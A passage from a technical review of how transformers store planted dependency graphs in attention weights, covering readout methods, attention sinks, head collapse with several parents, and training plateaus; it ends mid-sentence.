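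*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) also moves closer to ordinary transformers by dropping the disentangled architecture. It uses position weights that depend on the distance between two tokens, and proves that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer version of the model learns an induction head for first-order chains. These weights suit a chain, where the parent is always one step back, but they could not by themselves store an arbitrary tree, where the distance to the parent varies with position.

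The restriction to a few blocks of weights has proved harder to remove. In one experiment, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) still imposes a similar restriction by hand, projecting the weights of a three-layer transformer back onto a seven-dimensional set after every training step. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) instead derive such a restriction in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They prove that training never leaves a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and observe in experiments that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head. Within these three dimensions, the time until the head appears grows with the square of the sequence length. Their result holds for a minimal in-context learning task and a modified transformer, so it remains unproved that an unrestricted model must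 put an arbitrary planted tree in its position block.

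## Can the graph be read from the weights alone?

If training has written the planted graph into the first layer's position block, a researcher should be able to recover it without running the model on a single sequence. For a disentangled transformer with one head per layer, the readout works like this:

1. Take the position block of the first layer's matrix. It has one row and one column for each position.
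2. Apply the causal mask and then the softmax to each row, which gives a table of attention weights.
3. In every row from the second on, find the earlier position with the largest weight.
4. Decide whether the row belongs to a root. If it does, report nothing for that row.
5. Otherwise, report an arrow from the position found in step 3 to the row's own position.

Suppose the block for the six-position example holds a score of 5 for each true parent and 0 everywhere else. After step 2, positions 2 to 5 have weights of 0.993, 0.987, 0.980 and 0.974 on their parents. Position 6, a root, has a weight of 0.167 on each of the six positions. Step 3 finds all four parents, and the readout returns the right graph if step 4 treats the flat sixth row as a root.

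Step 4 causes the most trouble. A trained root row is never perfectly flat, so a readout needs a rule for how uneven a row must be before it counts as having a parent.

### The same block in a standard transformer

An ordinary transformer has no such block to cut out. Its input vector at each position is the sum of two embeddings, one list of numbers for the token and another for the position. One multiplication recovers the block. Let $P$ be the matrix whose columns are the position embeddings $p_1, \dots, p_T$, and let $Q$ and $K$ be the query and key matrices. Then

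$$B = P^\top Q K^\top P, \qquad B_{ij} = p_i^\top Q K^\top p_j,$$

holds the part of every first-layer score that depends only on the two positions, and steps 2 to 5 go through as before. Nichani and colleagues use the same multiplication, with the token embeddings included, in their proof that the two kinds of transformer are equivalent.

Biases and layer normalization complicate this in full language models. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out both effects for the first layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They split each attention score into six terms, one of which is $B_{ij}$. Another term comes from the query bias and depends only on the earlier position $j$. It raises or lowers a whole column, so reading the graph requires adding it to $B$.

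Layer normalization is harder to handle from the weights alone, because it divides the vector at each position by a standard deviation that depends on the token there. The entries of $B$ are then correct only up to a factor that changes with the sequence. Kamoda and colleagues identify this factor as the cause of GPT-2's strong first-layer attention to the first token. They still showed from the weights that this layer favours nearby positions regardless of the tokens.

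### What the weights leave open

Two models with different weights can compute the same attention pattern, so a readout should depend only on quantities that such models share. Queries and keys affect the scores only through their product. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) points this out for the case where each is a single number, so 2 and 3 give the same score as 6 and 1. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the general version, in which multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by the inverse of its transpose leaves every score unchanged. A readout should therefore not look for the graph in the query matrix alone. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) accordingly treats the query–key product and the value–output product as the meaningful quantities of a head.

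The softmax also lets a constant be added to every score in a row without changing the attention weights. For example, the scores 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 105, 100, 100, 100, 100 give identical weights. An entry of the position block is therefore meaningful only relative to the rest of its row, and a rule that compares raw entries across rows would be affected by these arbitrary constants. The gradient that reaches a row through the softmax always sums to zero, so plain gradient descent from zero keeps each row's sum at zero. It would store the pattern of row 5 as something like 4 on the parent and −1 on the other four positions, instead of 5 and 0.

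Less obviously, values can shift between blocks without changing any attention score. If a constant is added to column $j$ of the position block and subtracted from column $j$ of the block that combines the current token with position $j$, the two changes cancel in every score because every position holds exactly one token. But the readout uses only the position block, so it would show every later position attending more to $j$. In a standard transformer, moving a fixed vector from all the token embeddings to all the position embeddings has the same effect. Averaging the token–position block over the tokens and adding the result to the position block before step 2 corrects this. The correction is tiny when the other blocks are close to zero, which a researcher should check first.

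Heads have no fixed order either. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists their permutation among the symmetries of a transformer, so "head 3" in one training run has no special relation to head 3 in another.

### Score size and ranking

The same score produces very different attention weights at different positions, because the softmax divides by a sum over all candidates and later positions have more candidates. With a score of 5 on the parent and 0 elsewhere, the weight on the parent is $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or 0.97, at position 5 and $e^5/(e^5+999)$, or 0.13, at position 1,000.

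| Position | Weight on the parent at score 5 | Weight on each candidate if the position is a root | Score needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 9.1 |

The parent at position 1,000 still has about 148 times the weight of any other candidate. The other 999 together hold most of the weight only because there are so many of them.

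This rules out a single cutoff on attention weights. A cutoff of 0.15 would miss the true edge into position 1,000 and report a false one into position 6, the root in the small example. A cutoff on the gap between a row's two highest scores treats both positions correctly, since the gap is 5 at position 1,000 and 0 at position 6. The gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two corresponding weights, so it can be computed from the attention pattern alone.

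Late positions also take longer to train. A parent's score rises at a rate proportional to its current weight, which starts at $1/i$ for position $i$. At the start of training, the parent's score at position 1,000 therefore rises more than a hundred times more slowly than the one at position 5, if both parents are equally informative. In the proof by Nichani and colleagues, the parent ranks first after a single step, but the number of steps that guarantees a weight near 1 grows at least as fast as $T^2 \log T$. A model partway through training can thus rank the true parent first in every row but still give it low attention on average.

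Good prediction doesn't require a large attention weight either. If position 1,000 gives its parent a weight of 0.13, the vector it copies is 13% the parent's token and 87% an average over the other tokens. That average is nearly the same at all late positions, so it mostly cancels in the second layer's softmax. The second layer can make up for the weak copy with a matching score about eight times as large.

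### The single-parent experiments

The direct evidence for the readout comes from two-layer disentangled transformers with one head per layer. Nichani and colleagues let all blocks change during training, unlike in the theorem. They used 10 tokens, 20 positions and batches of 1,024 sequences over 131,072 steps, or about 134 million sequences if every batch was new. They drew each row of the transition matrix from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, which usually gives most of the probability to one or two tokens, so knowing a parent token makes its child much easier to predict.

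They show the weights for a chain, a list of input–output pairs and a random graph. In all three, only the position block of the first-layer matrix has large entries, and that block looks like the graph's adjacency matrix.

For a quantitative test, they trained models on 20 random graphs with 20 positions, this time with 3 tokens. Each position was a root with probability one half, and otherwise had a parent drawn uniformly from the earlier positions. First-layer attention on the true parent, averaged within each graph, had a mean of 0.837 and a standard deviation of 0.054 across the 20 graphs. Uniform attention would give about 0.14.

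This is strong evidence that the block encodes the graph, but it doesn't give the accuracy of a readout. A parent is certain to rank first if its weight exceeds one half. A mean of 0.837 guarantees this for only about two thirds of the positions with parents, because the remaining third could have weights of one half if all the others had weights of 1. The true share is probably much higher, since the researchers also plot the average weight at each position, and it is large throughout the sequence.

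The average leaves out roots, which is a bigger gap. A typical graph of this kind has 9 edges, but a readout without a root test would report 19, one into each of positions 2 to 20. Even if every true parent ranked first, precision would be 9/19 and the F1 score 0.64. How well the readout recovers these graphs therefore depends heavily on step 4, which the reported number doesn't test.

Nichani and colleagues also trained a standard transformer with feed-forward layers, again with 10 tokens and 20 positions. It used 30-dimensional vectors and fixed, random token and position embeddings. They show its first-layer attention pattern averaged over 1,024 sequences, which is approximately the adjacency matrix. This is weaker evidence that the graph can be read from the weights, because the average includes any influence of the tokens and can hide variation between sequences. For example, a head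 that attends to position 2 in half the sequences and to position 3 in the rest has the same average as one that always splits its attention evenly between them. Since the position embeddings were known, they could easily have computed $P^\top Q K^\top P$, which would be a more direct test.

### Roots and the first token

In the standard transformer trained on the random graph, the positions without parents (roots) seemed to attend to the first token. A readout that relies on roots having flat rows would report an edge from position 1 to each of them. A stricter cutoff may not help, because a root that attends strongly to the first token looks just like a child of that token.

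Even in the reduced model, the proof doesn't rule this out for early roots. For a root at position $i$, the proof bounds the deviation from the even weight $1/i$ by a constant times $T \log T / (\sqrt{T_{\text{eff}}}\, i^2)$. When $T_{\text{eff}} = T$, the bound is smaller than $1/i$ only beyond about position $\sqrt{T} \log T$. If the unknown constant were 1, that would be position 13 out of 20, or 218 out of 1,000.

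Similarly, many positions in large language models give most of their attention to the first token, regardless of what it is. This pattern is called an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a common explanation is that the weights must sum to 1 even when nothing earlier is relevant, which is the same constraint that applies to roots.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the planted-graph case. The sequences begin with a start symbol and then follow a fixed Markov chain over characters, except that after any of three trigger characters, the next character repeats the one before the trigger. In a trained one-layer transformer, the feed-forward layer handled the ordinary transitions and the single attention head handled the copying. At a trigger, the head attended to the previous character.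 Everywhere else it attended to the start symbol, whose value vector was small, so the head contributed almost nothing. A root in a planted graph is much like an ordinary character here, since the head has nothing to retrieve for either.

Some tasks make a sink unavoidable in softmax attention. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) studied a task in which the model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position without a trigger. ReLU attention, which replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to 1, can solve the task with no attention on the first token.

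The theorem doesn't apply to the planted-graph task, where the loss depends only on the prediction at the last position. The hand-built solution approaches the lowest loss without any sink. A sink might still help reduce leakage from roots into the prediction. A root that copies position 1 also copies that position's embedding, which later layers could treat as a sign that the root has no parent. This is a guess, and Nichani and colleagues note the pattern without explaining it.

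Deleting all edges from position 1 is a poor remedy, because the first token can be a real parent. In the six-position example, it is the parent of positions 2 and 3. If the readout finds all four true edges plus a false one from position 1 to position 6, its F1 score is 0.89. Deleting all edges from position 1 removes the false edge and two true ones, and F1 falls to 0.67.

Changing the model before training looks more promising. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes models with learnable key biases, which give each head an extra slot that can receive attention but represents no token. The sink moved from the first token to this slot, and the models performed about as well as before. In a planted-graph model, such a slot could serve as a "no parent" column, though nothing would force roots to attend to it.

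### Other models whose weights people have read

The best independent check on the weight readout uses a chain-like pattern. Muşat and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers on lists of item–label pairs, with 32 tokens and 32 positions. Its layers add their outputs in the usual way, so its weights aren't disentangled. They multiplied the first layer's query–key product by the position embeddings on both sides and found that the entries linking each position to the previous one dominated the resulting block. The method therefore works in at least one ordinary architecture. The result also illustrates the problem with roots. If the pattern holds for items as well as labels, the readout would include an edge from each label to the next item, although only labels require information about the preceding token.

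*Selective Induction Heads* (2025) compares three-layer standard and disentangled transformers on a related task, in which the distance to the parent changes between sequences. Both produced attention maps that agree with a hand-built solution. This supports using disentangled models as stand-ins for standard ones, but the evidence again comes from attention on sequences rather than from the weights.

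A more ambitious approach translates the whole model into a program in RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did this for small GPT-2-style models in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. The translation splits each first-layer head into four parts, including the position block. A second stage deletes every part that the model's output doesn't need and tries to replace the remaining tables with simple rules, such as "attend to the position one step back". The researchers count the translation as successful if the program matches the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

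For a model trained to copy strings without repeated letters, this pipeline produced an induction head, including the rule for looking one step back. For another model, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, it reduced a program of 16,201,616 lines to three lines. Where models also worked on strings longer than those in training, the pipeline succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed on every task and language where models didn't generalize in this way.

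These success rates may not carry over to planted graphs. A model that has memorized an arbitrary tree over 20 positions has learned no parent for position 21, so it can't generalize to longer strings. The researchers' library also included the rule for a chain from the start, but it would not include an arbitrary tree. For tables that match no rule, the pipeline searches for a sparse table of whole numbers, which is at least the right form for an adjacency matrix. The method also needs example inputs to determine what to delete, so it doesn't rely on the weights alone.

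*Weights to Code* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by changing the model. It extends the transformer programs of Friedman and colleagues, gradually making the network's computation discrete during training so that code can be extracted afterwards. This makes the model easier to read but doesn't show that an ordinary model would have stored the same algorithm.

### What the readout needs in advance

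In the two-layer experiments, the theory specifies the first layer and the position block, and there is only one head to choose, so a researcher can decide where to look before seeing the planted graph. With more layers and heads, researchers often use the true graph to find where it appears.

*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) examines TabPFN v2, a transformer for tabular data with 12 layers and 6 heads per layer, on synthetic data with known causal graphs. Attention from the target variable to the other variables became a reliable sign of direct causes only in later layers. For edges between the other variables, no single head was enough, so the paper fitted a logistic regression to the attention weights of all six heads, with the true edges as labels. Testing on held-out pairs guards against overfitting, but the method still requires knowing many of the edges beforehand.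 It would count as recovering the graph only if a regression fitted on some graphs worked on new ones without further labels.

Choosing a head without knowing the graph is possible but risky. For instance, picking the head whose attention rows are most concentrated could select one that puts all its attention on the first token. Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a layer or head by measuring how strongly the output responds to each input, though they still need a cutoff.

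The cutoff for roots is easier to set fairly. A researcher can train the same architecture on other planted graphs, including one with no edges, find the score gap that best separates roots from children, and apply it unchanged to the graph in question. A sink would still make this rule fail, so the trial graphs should include roots that attend to position 1. Step 3 also can't report a second parent, whatever the cutoff, because it keeps only the largest weight in each row.

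## What happens when a token has several parents?

In many sequences, tokens have more than one parent. In an n-gram model, for example, the probabilities for each token depend on the $n-1$ tokens before it, so every position after the first few has $n-1$ parents.

Nichani and colleagues extend their task to tokens with several parents. Every position is either a root or has exactly $k$ parents, and the transition matrix becomes a larger table with one row for each combination of parent tokens. With 10 letters, the table has 100 rows for two parents and 1,000 for three. The target now has $k$ parents, which can be anywhere in the sequence.

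### One head per parent

Nichani and colleagues write down weights that solve this task with $k$ heads in the first layer, each copying one parent. In a five-position example graph from Cheng and colleagues, positions 1 and 2 are roots and the other three have two parents each.

| Position | Parents | Head 1 attends to | Head 2 attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 3 |
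| 5 | 2 and 4 | 2 | 4 |

The second layer still has one head. It compares the tokens copied to the last position with those copied to every other position, and the score is $\beta_2$ times the number of parents that match. With a large $\beta_2$, almost all the weight goes to positions where every parent matches, and the model averages the tokens there. Partial matches make this harder than the single-parent case. With two parents and 10 equally common, independent letters, 1 position in 100 matches on both parents and 18 match on exactly one. At $\beta_2 = 5$, the partial matches together get 11% of the weight.

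In this solution, the last row of each position block means something different from the others. The target comes after position $T$, so position $T$ has to collect the target's parents, and row $T$ points to them instead of to $T$'s own parents. Reading row $T$ like the other rows therefore assigns the target's edges to position $T$.

The heads also have to be consistent from row to row. Two heads can be swapped entirely without effect, but not in just one row. Suppose head 1 copies the first parent in every other row, but in row 4 it copies position 3, the second parent, while head 2 copies position 1, the first. The second layer would then compare position 4's second parent with the first parents of other positions. The model would count the wrong matches, because the transition table generally treats first and second parents differently. The heads therefore encode both the set of parents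 and each parent's place in the table. To recover only the graph, a readout can process each head separately and combine the edges.

Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled transformers on three graphs in which positions have several parents. The parents of position $i$ were the two positions before it in the first graph, positions $i-1$ and $\lfloor (i-1)/2 \rfloor$ in the second, and the three positions before it in the third. In all three, each first-layer head learned one parent per position, as in the hand-built solution. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for single parents, because all three graphs follow a simple rule and they show the attention patterns without reporting the average attention on true parents.

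In the experiments, the attention weights also began as small random numbers (standard deviation 0.01) instead of zeros. Nichani and colleagues write that this "was necessary to break the symmetry between the heads". They leave open how to prove that training then leads the heads to different parents.

### Why heads collapse onto one parent

If two heads start with the same weights and later layers use their outputs in the same way, swapping the heads leaves the model unchanged. Both heads therefore receive the same gradient at every training step, so they stay identical however long training lasts.

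Random starting weights remove the exact tie, but they don't guarantee that the heads find different parents. In the single-parent proof, training moves attention towards the candidate with the highest dependence score. Cheng and colleagues consider what happens when $K$ heads all follow one such score. The objective to maximize is

$$\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\sum_{i,j} I(s_i; s_j)\, a^{\ell}_{ij},$$

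where $a^{\ell}_{ij}$ is the attention of head $\ell$ from position $i$ to position $j$, and $I$ is the mutual information.

If a position has two parents whose mutual information with it is 0.30 and 0.20, two heads on the stronger parent contribute 0.60 to the sum, whereas one head on each parent contributes 0.50. The objective is therefore higher when the heads duplicate each other. Changing the starting point doesn't prevent this. If a head begins with 40% of its attention on the stronger parent and 60% on the weaker one, its weighted average is 0.24. The stronger parent is above that average, so its attention score rises, while the weaker parent's score falls.

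Cheng and colleagues call this outcome head collapse. It occurred in their experiments on a 10-position graph with both ordinary and chi-squared mutual information. When every child has two parents, a collapsed model can find only half of the edges, so its recall is at most 0.5 and its F1 at most 0.67.

Pairwise scores can also miss the parents. In a tree, no earlier position carries more information about a token than its parent does, but with two parents this is guaranteed only for the pair taken together. Suppose positions 1 and 2 hold independent fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and both are parents of positions 3 and 4. Each child is 1 if its parents differ and 0 if they agree, except that its value is independently flipped with probability 0.1. Each parent alone has zero mutual information with position 4, but positions 3 and 4 agree 82% of the time, so a ranking by mutual information would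 pick position 3 as the parent of position 4.

A prediction loss doesn't have the same bias towards duplicates, because all the heads contribute to one prediction. Once one head has copied a parent's token, a second copy adds little, but copying the other parent's token can still lower the loss.

### A separate score for each head

Cheng and colleagues prevent collapse by giving each head its own score. They start from the marginal transition kernel $\pi^{\ell}(s' \mid s)$, the probability that a child holds $s'$ when its $\ell$-th parent holds $s$, averaged over the other parents. Their kernel-guided mutual information measures how well a pair of positions fits the kernel of parent $\ell$. One version uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

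$$\tilde I^{\,\ell}_{\mathrm{KL}}(s_i; s_j) = \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'} P(s_j = s)\,\pi^{\ell}(s' \mid s)\,\log \frac{P(s_j = s,\, s_i = s')}{P(s_j = s)\,P(s_i = s')}\Big].$$

Ordinary mutual information contains the same logarithm but weights it by the actual probabilities of each pair of tokens. Here the weights are the probabilities that the pair would have if $j$ were the $\ell$-th parent of $i$. Let $q$ stand for these hypothetical probabilities and $p_j$ for the actual ones. If every position has the same letter frequencies, the score can be rewritten as

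$$\tilde I^{\,\ell}_{\mathrm{KL}}(s_i; s_j) = \mathbb E_\pi\big[\,I(q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_j)\,\big],$$

where $I(q)$ is the mutual information of a pair with probabilities $q$. The first term is the same for every candidate. The second is zero if $p_j$ equals $q$, as it should for the true $\ell$-th parent, and otherwise lowers the score. Each head therefore has a different best candidate, provided that the parents have different kernels. The method assumes that they do, which rules out the coin-flip example, where both kernels are uniform.

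A chi-squared version has the same formula as $g_{ij}$, the quantity that drives the first layer's gradient in the single-parent proof, but with $\pi$ replaced by $\pi^{\ell}$.

The new objective has the same form as the old one, with $\tilde I^{\,\ell}$ in place of $I$. Gradient ascent adjusts the position blocks, which all start at zero. Cheng and colleagues define the information gap as the smallest difference in score between the best and second-best candidates in any row of any head. If the estimated scores are accurate to within a quarter of this gap, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, after enough steps (polynomial in the size of the graph), each head puts more than $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention on its best candidate in every non-root row. For the KL version, a further theorem shows that this candidate is the $\ell$-th parent, so the heads together reproduce the adjacency matrix. The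 chi-squared version has no such guarantee, although it also found the right graph in the experiments. As with single parents, attention in root rows stays nearly even if the estimation errors are small.

The proof of the KL theorem has a gap. It relies on every child and its $\ell$-th parent having the same pair probabilities throughout the graph. Cheng and colleagues prove this for chains in which each token depends on the $K$ tokens just before it, but their statement that it extends to other graphs is false in general. Suppose a child is 1 with probability 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 or 0.8 when its parents are 00, 01, 10 or 11. In the stationary distribution, a token is 1 with probability 0.58. In the five-position graph, position 3 is 1 with this probability, but position 4 is 1 with probability 0.69 because the joint probabilities of its parents, positions 1 and 3, differ from those of neighbours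 in a chain. The true parent may still have the highest score in such a graph, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

### The 10-position comparison

Cheng and colleagues tested the KL version on a graph with two roots and eight children. Each child has two parents, which makes 16 edges. Each token takes one of three values, and one fixed transition table generates all the data. They ran their method and five established algorithms on five datasets of 10,000 samples each.

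| Method | How it works | Given the order of the positions? | F1 | Structural Hamming distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One kernel-guided score per head | Yes | 1.000 | 0.0 | 0.057 |
| Hill climbing | Improves a graph one edge at a time | Yes | 1.000 | 0.0 | 1.134 |
| A* search | Searches for the best-scoring graph | Yes | 1.000 | 0.0 | 1.113 |
| MMHC | Combines independence tests with hill climbing | No | 0.581 | 6.0 | 1.830 |
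| PC | Tests for conditional independence | No | 0.267 | 11.6 | 0.096 |
| NOTEARS | Fits a weighted graph by continuous optimization | Yes | 0.210 | 22.2 | 7.279 |

The new method is as accurate as hill climbing and A* search. We can learn little about attention from the lower scores of PC, MMHC and NOTEARS. PC and MMHC had to infer each edge's direction, while the other methods used the fact that edges only run forward. NOTEARS was designed for linear relations, which are a poor match for three unordered categories.

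A perfect F1 also depends on how the evaluation treats position 2. This position is a root, but position 1 is the only candidate parent in its row, so the weight there is always 1. Reporting that edge would lower F1 to 0.97, so the evaluation must use the knowledge that position 2 is a root.

The time of 0.057 seconds is hard to interpret because Cheng and colleagues don't say whether it includes estimating the scores. Their algorithm takes the estimates as input, so the time may cover only the gradient ascent. The other methods start from the samples. If the scores are available, gradient ascent isn't necessary, since picking the largest score in each row of each head gives the same graph.

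Most of the difficulty lies in obtaining those scores, which depend on the marginal kernels. Estimating these kernels requires examples with known parents. For the chi-squared version, Cheng and colleagues append $K$ random tokens to each sequence, then a token generated with those $K$ as its parents, so each sequence includes one labelled example. They describe no estimator for the KL version, and their attention maps for it use exact scores calculated from the known distribution. If the comparison also used exact scores, their method relied on information unavailable to the other methods.

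In these experiments, the model's value matrices are fixed so that it outputs its own attention patterns rather than token predictions. These patterns depend only on the position blocks, and the tokens influence training only through the scores. The experiments therefore train a model specifically to learn a graph, rather than reading one from a trained predictor. They show that several heads can store a graph with several parents per position, and that a suitable objective can make them learn it. They do not show whether next-token prediction would do the same.

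An appendix to the paper describes a problem that also affects predictors. It uses two heads on a graph in which three of the children have only one parent. At two of these children, both heads attended to that parent. At the third, one head attended to the parent and the other spread its attention over positions that weren't parents. Cheng and colleagues suggest keeping only the heads whose attention is concentrated, which works here. But head collapse also puts both heads on the same parent, so this pattern doesn't show whether the position has one parent or the model has missed another.

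### Which parents does training select?

*Unveiling Induction Heads* analyses a model that predicts tokens whose parents are at fixed distances, such as one and two tokens back. The first layer has a head for every distance in a window, and a feed-forward network combines the tokens these heads copy. For each set of distances up to a maximum size, this network has a coefficient that controls how much a match on the whole set counts in the second layer. In the paper's theorem, training happens in three stages, changing first the coefficients, then the first-layer heads, and finally the strength of the second layer's matching.

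In the first stage, one set of distances grows faster than all the others and ends up dominating. It is the set $\mathcal D$ with the highest modified chi-squared mutual information,

$$\tilde I(\mathcal D) = \mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{e} \frac{P(e \mid z_{\mathcal D})^2}{P(e)} - 1\Big)\, P(z_{\mathcal D})\Big],$$

where $z_{\mathcal D}$ stands for the tokens at those distances and $e$ for the possible next tokens. The part in large round brackets measures how much $z_{\mathcal D}$ reveals about the next token. The factor $P(z_{\mathcal D})$ penalizes large sets. It enters because a set gains only from places in the sequence where its whole combination of tokens recurs, and longer combinations recur less often. If all combinations of $S$ letters are equally likely, the score is the ordinary chi-squared mutual information divided by $S$ once for every distance in the set.

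This penalty can exclude a real parent. Suppose the only letters are A and B, and each token repeats the token two positions before it with probability 0.95 after an A and 0.65 after a B. Both of the two preceding tokens are then parents.

| Distances in the set | Chi-squared mutual information | Divided by | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.11 |

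The training described in the theorem selects only distance 2, although using both parents would predict better in a long sequence. Longer sequences don't remove the penalty, because the score doesn't depend on sequence length.

According to *Unveiling Induction Heads*, when all combinations are equally likely, the selected set is exactly the true set if each token has a single parent or if the network may use only sets of the correct size. In other cases, the selected set can omit parents or include informative tokens that aren't parents, but it is never larger than the true set.

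Head collapse can't occur here, because the theorem requires each head to favour a different distance at initialization. This helps the proof but makes it harder to read the parents from attention. In one experiment, the model had three heads and the parents were one and two tokens back. Two heads learned to concentrate on the parents, while the third stayed close to its initial weights, which under the theorem's conditions favour the token three back. Treating each head's top-weighted token as a parent would add a false parent at every position. The evidence that the model ignores the third head is in the feed-forward network, so it can't be found by reading attention alone.

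### Plateaus with some of the parents

If heads start out nearly alike, the model tends to learn parents one at a time. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers with three heads per layer on sequences in which each token depends on the two before it. The models first used letter counts, then one previous token, as models trained on chains do. They used both parents only after another long plateau.

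Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why the plateaus last so long. For any weight $\theta$, the gradient of the expected loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{s}\big(p_\theta(s \mid x) - p(s \mid x)\big)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(s \mid x)}{\partial \theta}\Big],$$

where $p_\theta(s \mid x)$ is the model's probability for the next token $s$ after the sequence $x$, and $p(s \mid x)$ is the true one. The gradient is thus the average of the model's error multiplied by the effect of the weight on the prediction.

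When a task depends on the last three tokens, a model that makes the best possible prediction from the last one alone is wrong in most individual cases. For any given last token, however, its errors average to zero over the tokens it ignores. If a small change in the weights also affects the prediction only through the last token, the effect is uncorrelated with the errors. Their product therefore averages to zero, and the gradient carries no signal about the missing parents.

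Varre and colleagues construct weights with this property for a simplified two-layer disentangled transformer. The gradient vanishes only in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large weights. At realistic sizes it is small but not zero, so training slows down but eventually makes progress again. In their experiment with three parents, the test loss plateaued at the levels that ideal predictors reach using none, one and two of the parents. The argument also applies to parents that aren't adjacent, such as the tokens two and four positions back. Varre and colleagues note that the initial weights in *Unveiling Induction Heads* remove these stages because they point the heads at different tokens from the start.

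### From competition to specialization

The loss curve alone doesn't show what the heads are doing during a plateau. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, tracked the attention patterns themselves. In their main example, each token depends on the 12 tokens before it, which form three groups of four. Each group contributes separately to the next token's scores, some more than others. The same rules generate every sequence, so a one-layer, three-head transformer can store them in its weights.

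All three heads first attended to the most influential group and later specialised in different groups. The F1 values in this table are for an ideal readout that reports every distance that at least one head clearly favours.

| Training step | Attention of the three heads | Parents found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Even over all positions | 0 of 12 | 0 |
| 60 | All on the first group, with a little on the second | 4 of 12 | 0.50 |
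| 300 | Two on the first group, one on the second | 8 of 12 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | One on each group | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |

A readout taken at step 60 would contain no false edges, but it would miss two thirds of the parents. This would be hard to notice without the true graph, because the heads would look sharply focused and would all give the same edges. With planted data, the omission would show up as a gap between the model's loss and the lowest achievable loss. Without the graph, that lowest loss is unknown, and a plateau can easily be mistaken for the end of training.

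Yüksel and colleagues explain the sequence of stages with a simplified regression model. If the model's $h$ heads are identical and start with at least as much weight on the most important position as on any other, they all converge to that position, and each supplies $1/h$ of the position's effect on the prediction. Heads that differ slightly at the start stay close to this shared path for a time that grows with the logarithm of one over the initial difference.

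Eventually one head shifts its attention from the first position towards the second. While it still attends partly to the first, the values it is learning for the second also add an unwanted term based on the first token. The other heads cancel this term by learning its opposite. Yüksel and colleagues found the same opposing values in a small transformer trained on the original prediction task, which suggests that the regression model captures more than the existence of stages. They also prove that, in an approximate version of these equations and under further conditions on the starting point, the departing head ends up attending only to the second position.

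Their experiments also confirm how much the initial attention weights matter. When all the weights began at exactly zero, the heads remained identical and the model learned only one group. Smaller random initial weights delayed the later stages. Differences in the groups' influence also matter. When all three groups were equally influential, the model learned one first and then the other two together.

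The readout rule affects the result even after the heads have specialized. Each head spreads its attention over four parents, so a rule that takes only the top weight from each head would find 3 of the 12 parents, for an F1 of 0.40. In some circuits, a single head attends to all the parents. The model can use the most recent token directly through the residual stream, so this token's attention weight differed from those of the other parents. A cutoff that suits the others could misclassify it.

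Longer training doesn't always recover the full graph. With smaller datasets, Yüksel and colleagues saw fewer stages before the validation loss reached its minimum. A model trained on 600 samples attended mostly to the first two groups and very little to the third, even after it began to fit noise in the training data.

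## What does attention show when the graph changes from one sequence to the next?

If the planted graph varies between sequences, a head that relies only on its position block can match only one graph, because its attention pattern never changes. With three equally likely graphs, it would match the correct one for a third of the sequences. The model's attention has to depend on the tokens to do better, because they are the only evidence of which graph produced the sequence.

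The weights can still store the set of graphs that occur in training, along with a procedure for comparing those graphs with a sequence. In that case, a researcher who reads only the weights can recover at most the set. To find the graph of a particular sequence, the researcher has to run the model on it and look at a layer after the comparison.

### A task with an unknown lag

D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion designed a simple task of this kind in *Selective Induction Heads*. Each token depends on the token $k$ steps back. The lag $k$ is the same throughout a sequence, but each new sequence gets a random lag from a small set such as 1, 2 and 3. The first tokens, up to the largest possible lag, are roots drawn from the stationary distribution.

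The transition matrix $\pi$ is the same in all sequences. This reverses the task of Nichani and colleagues, in which the graph stayed fixed and the matrix changed. Here the model can store the matrix in its weights, but it has to infer the graph from the sequence.

A model could in principle ignore the lag and estimate how each token depends on the three before it. With five letters, that requires a table of $5^4 = 625$ probabilities, and the sequences in the experiments have only 128 tokens. Comparing three known candidates for the lag takes far less data.

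D'Angelo and colleagues wrote down weights for a three-layer disentangled transformer that makes this comparison.

1. **Layer one scores every lag at every position.** The position block gives a large positive score to each allowed lag and a large negative score to everything else. The block that compares tokens holds the logarithms of the transition probabilities. After the softmax, the attention from position $i$ to position $i-k$ is

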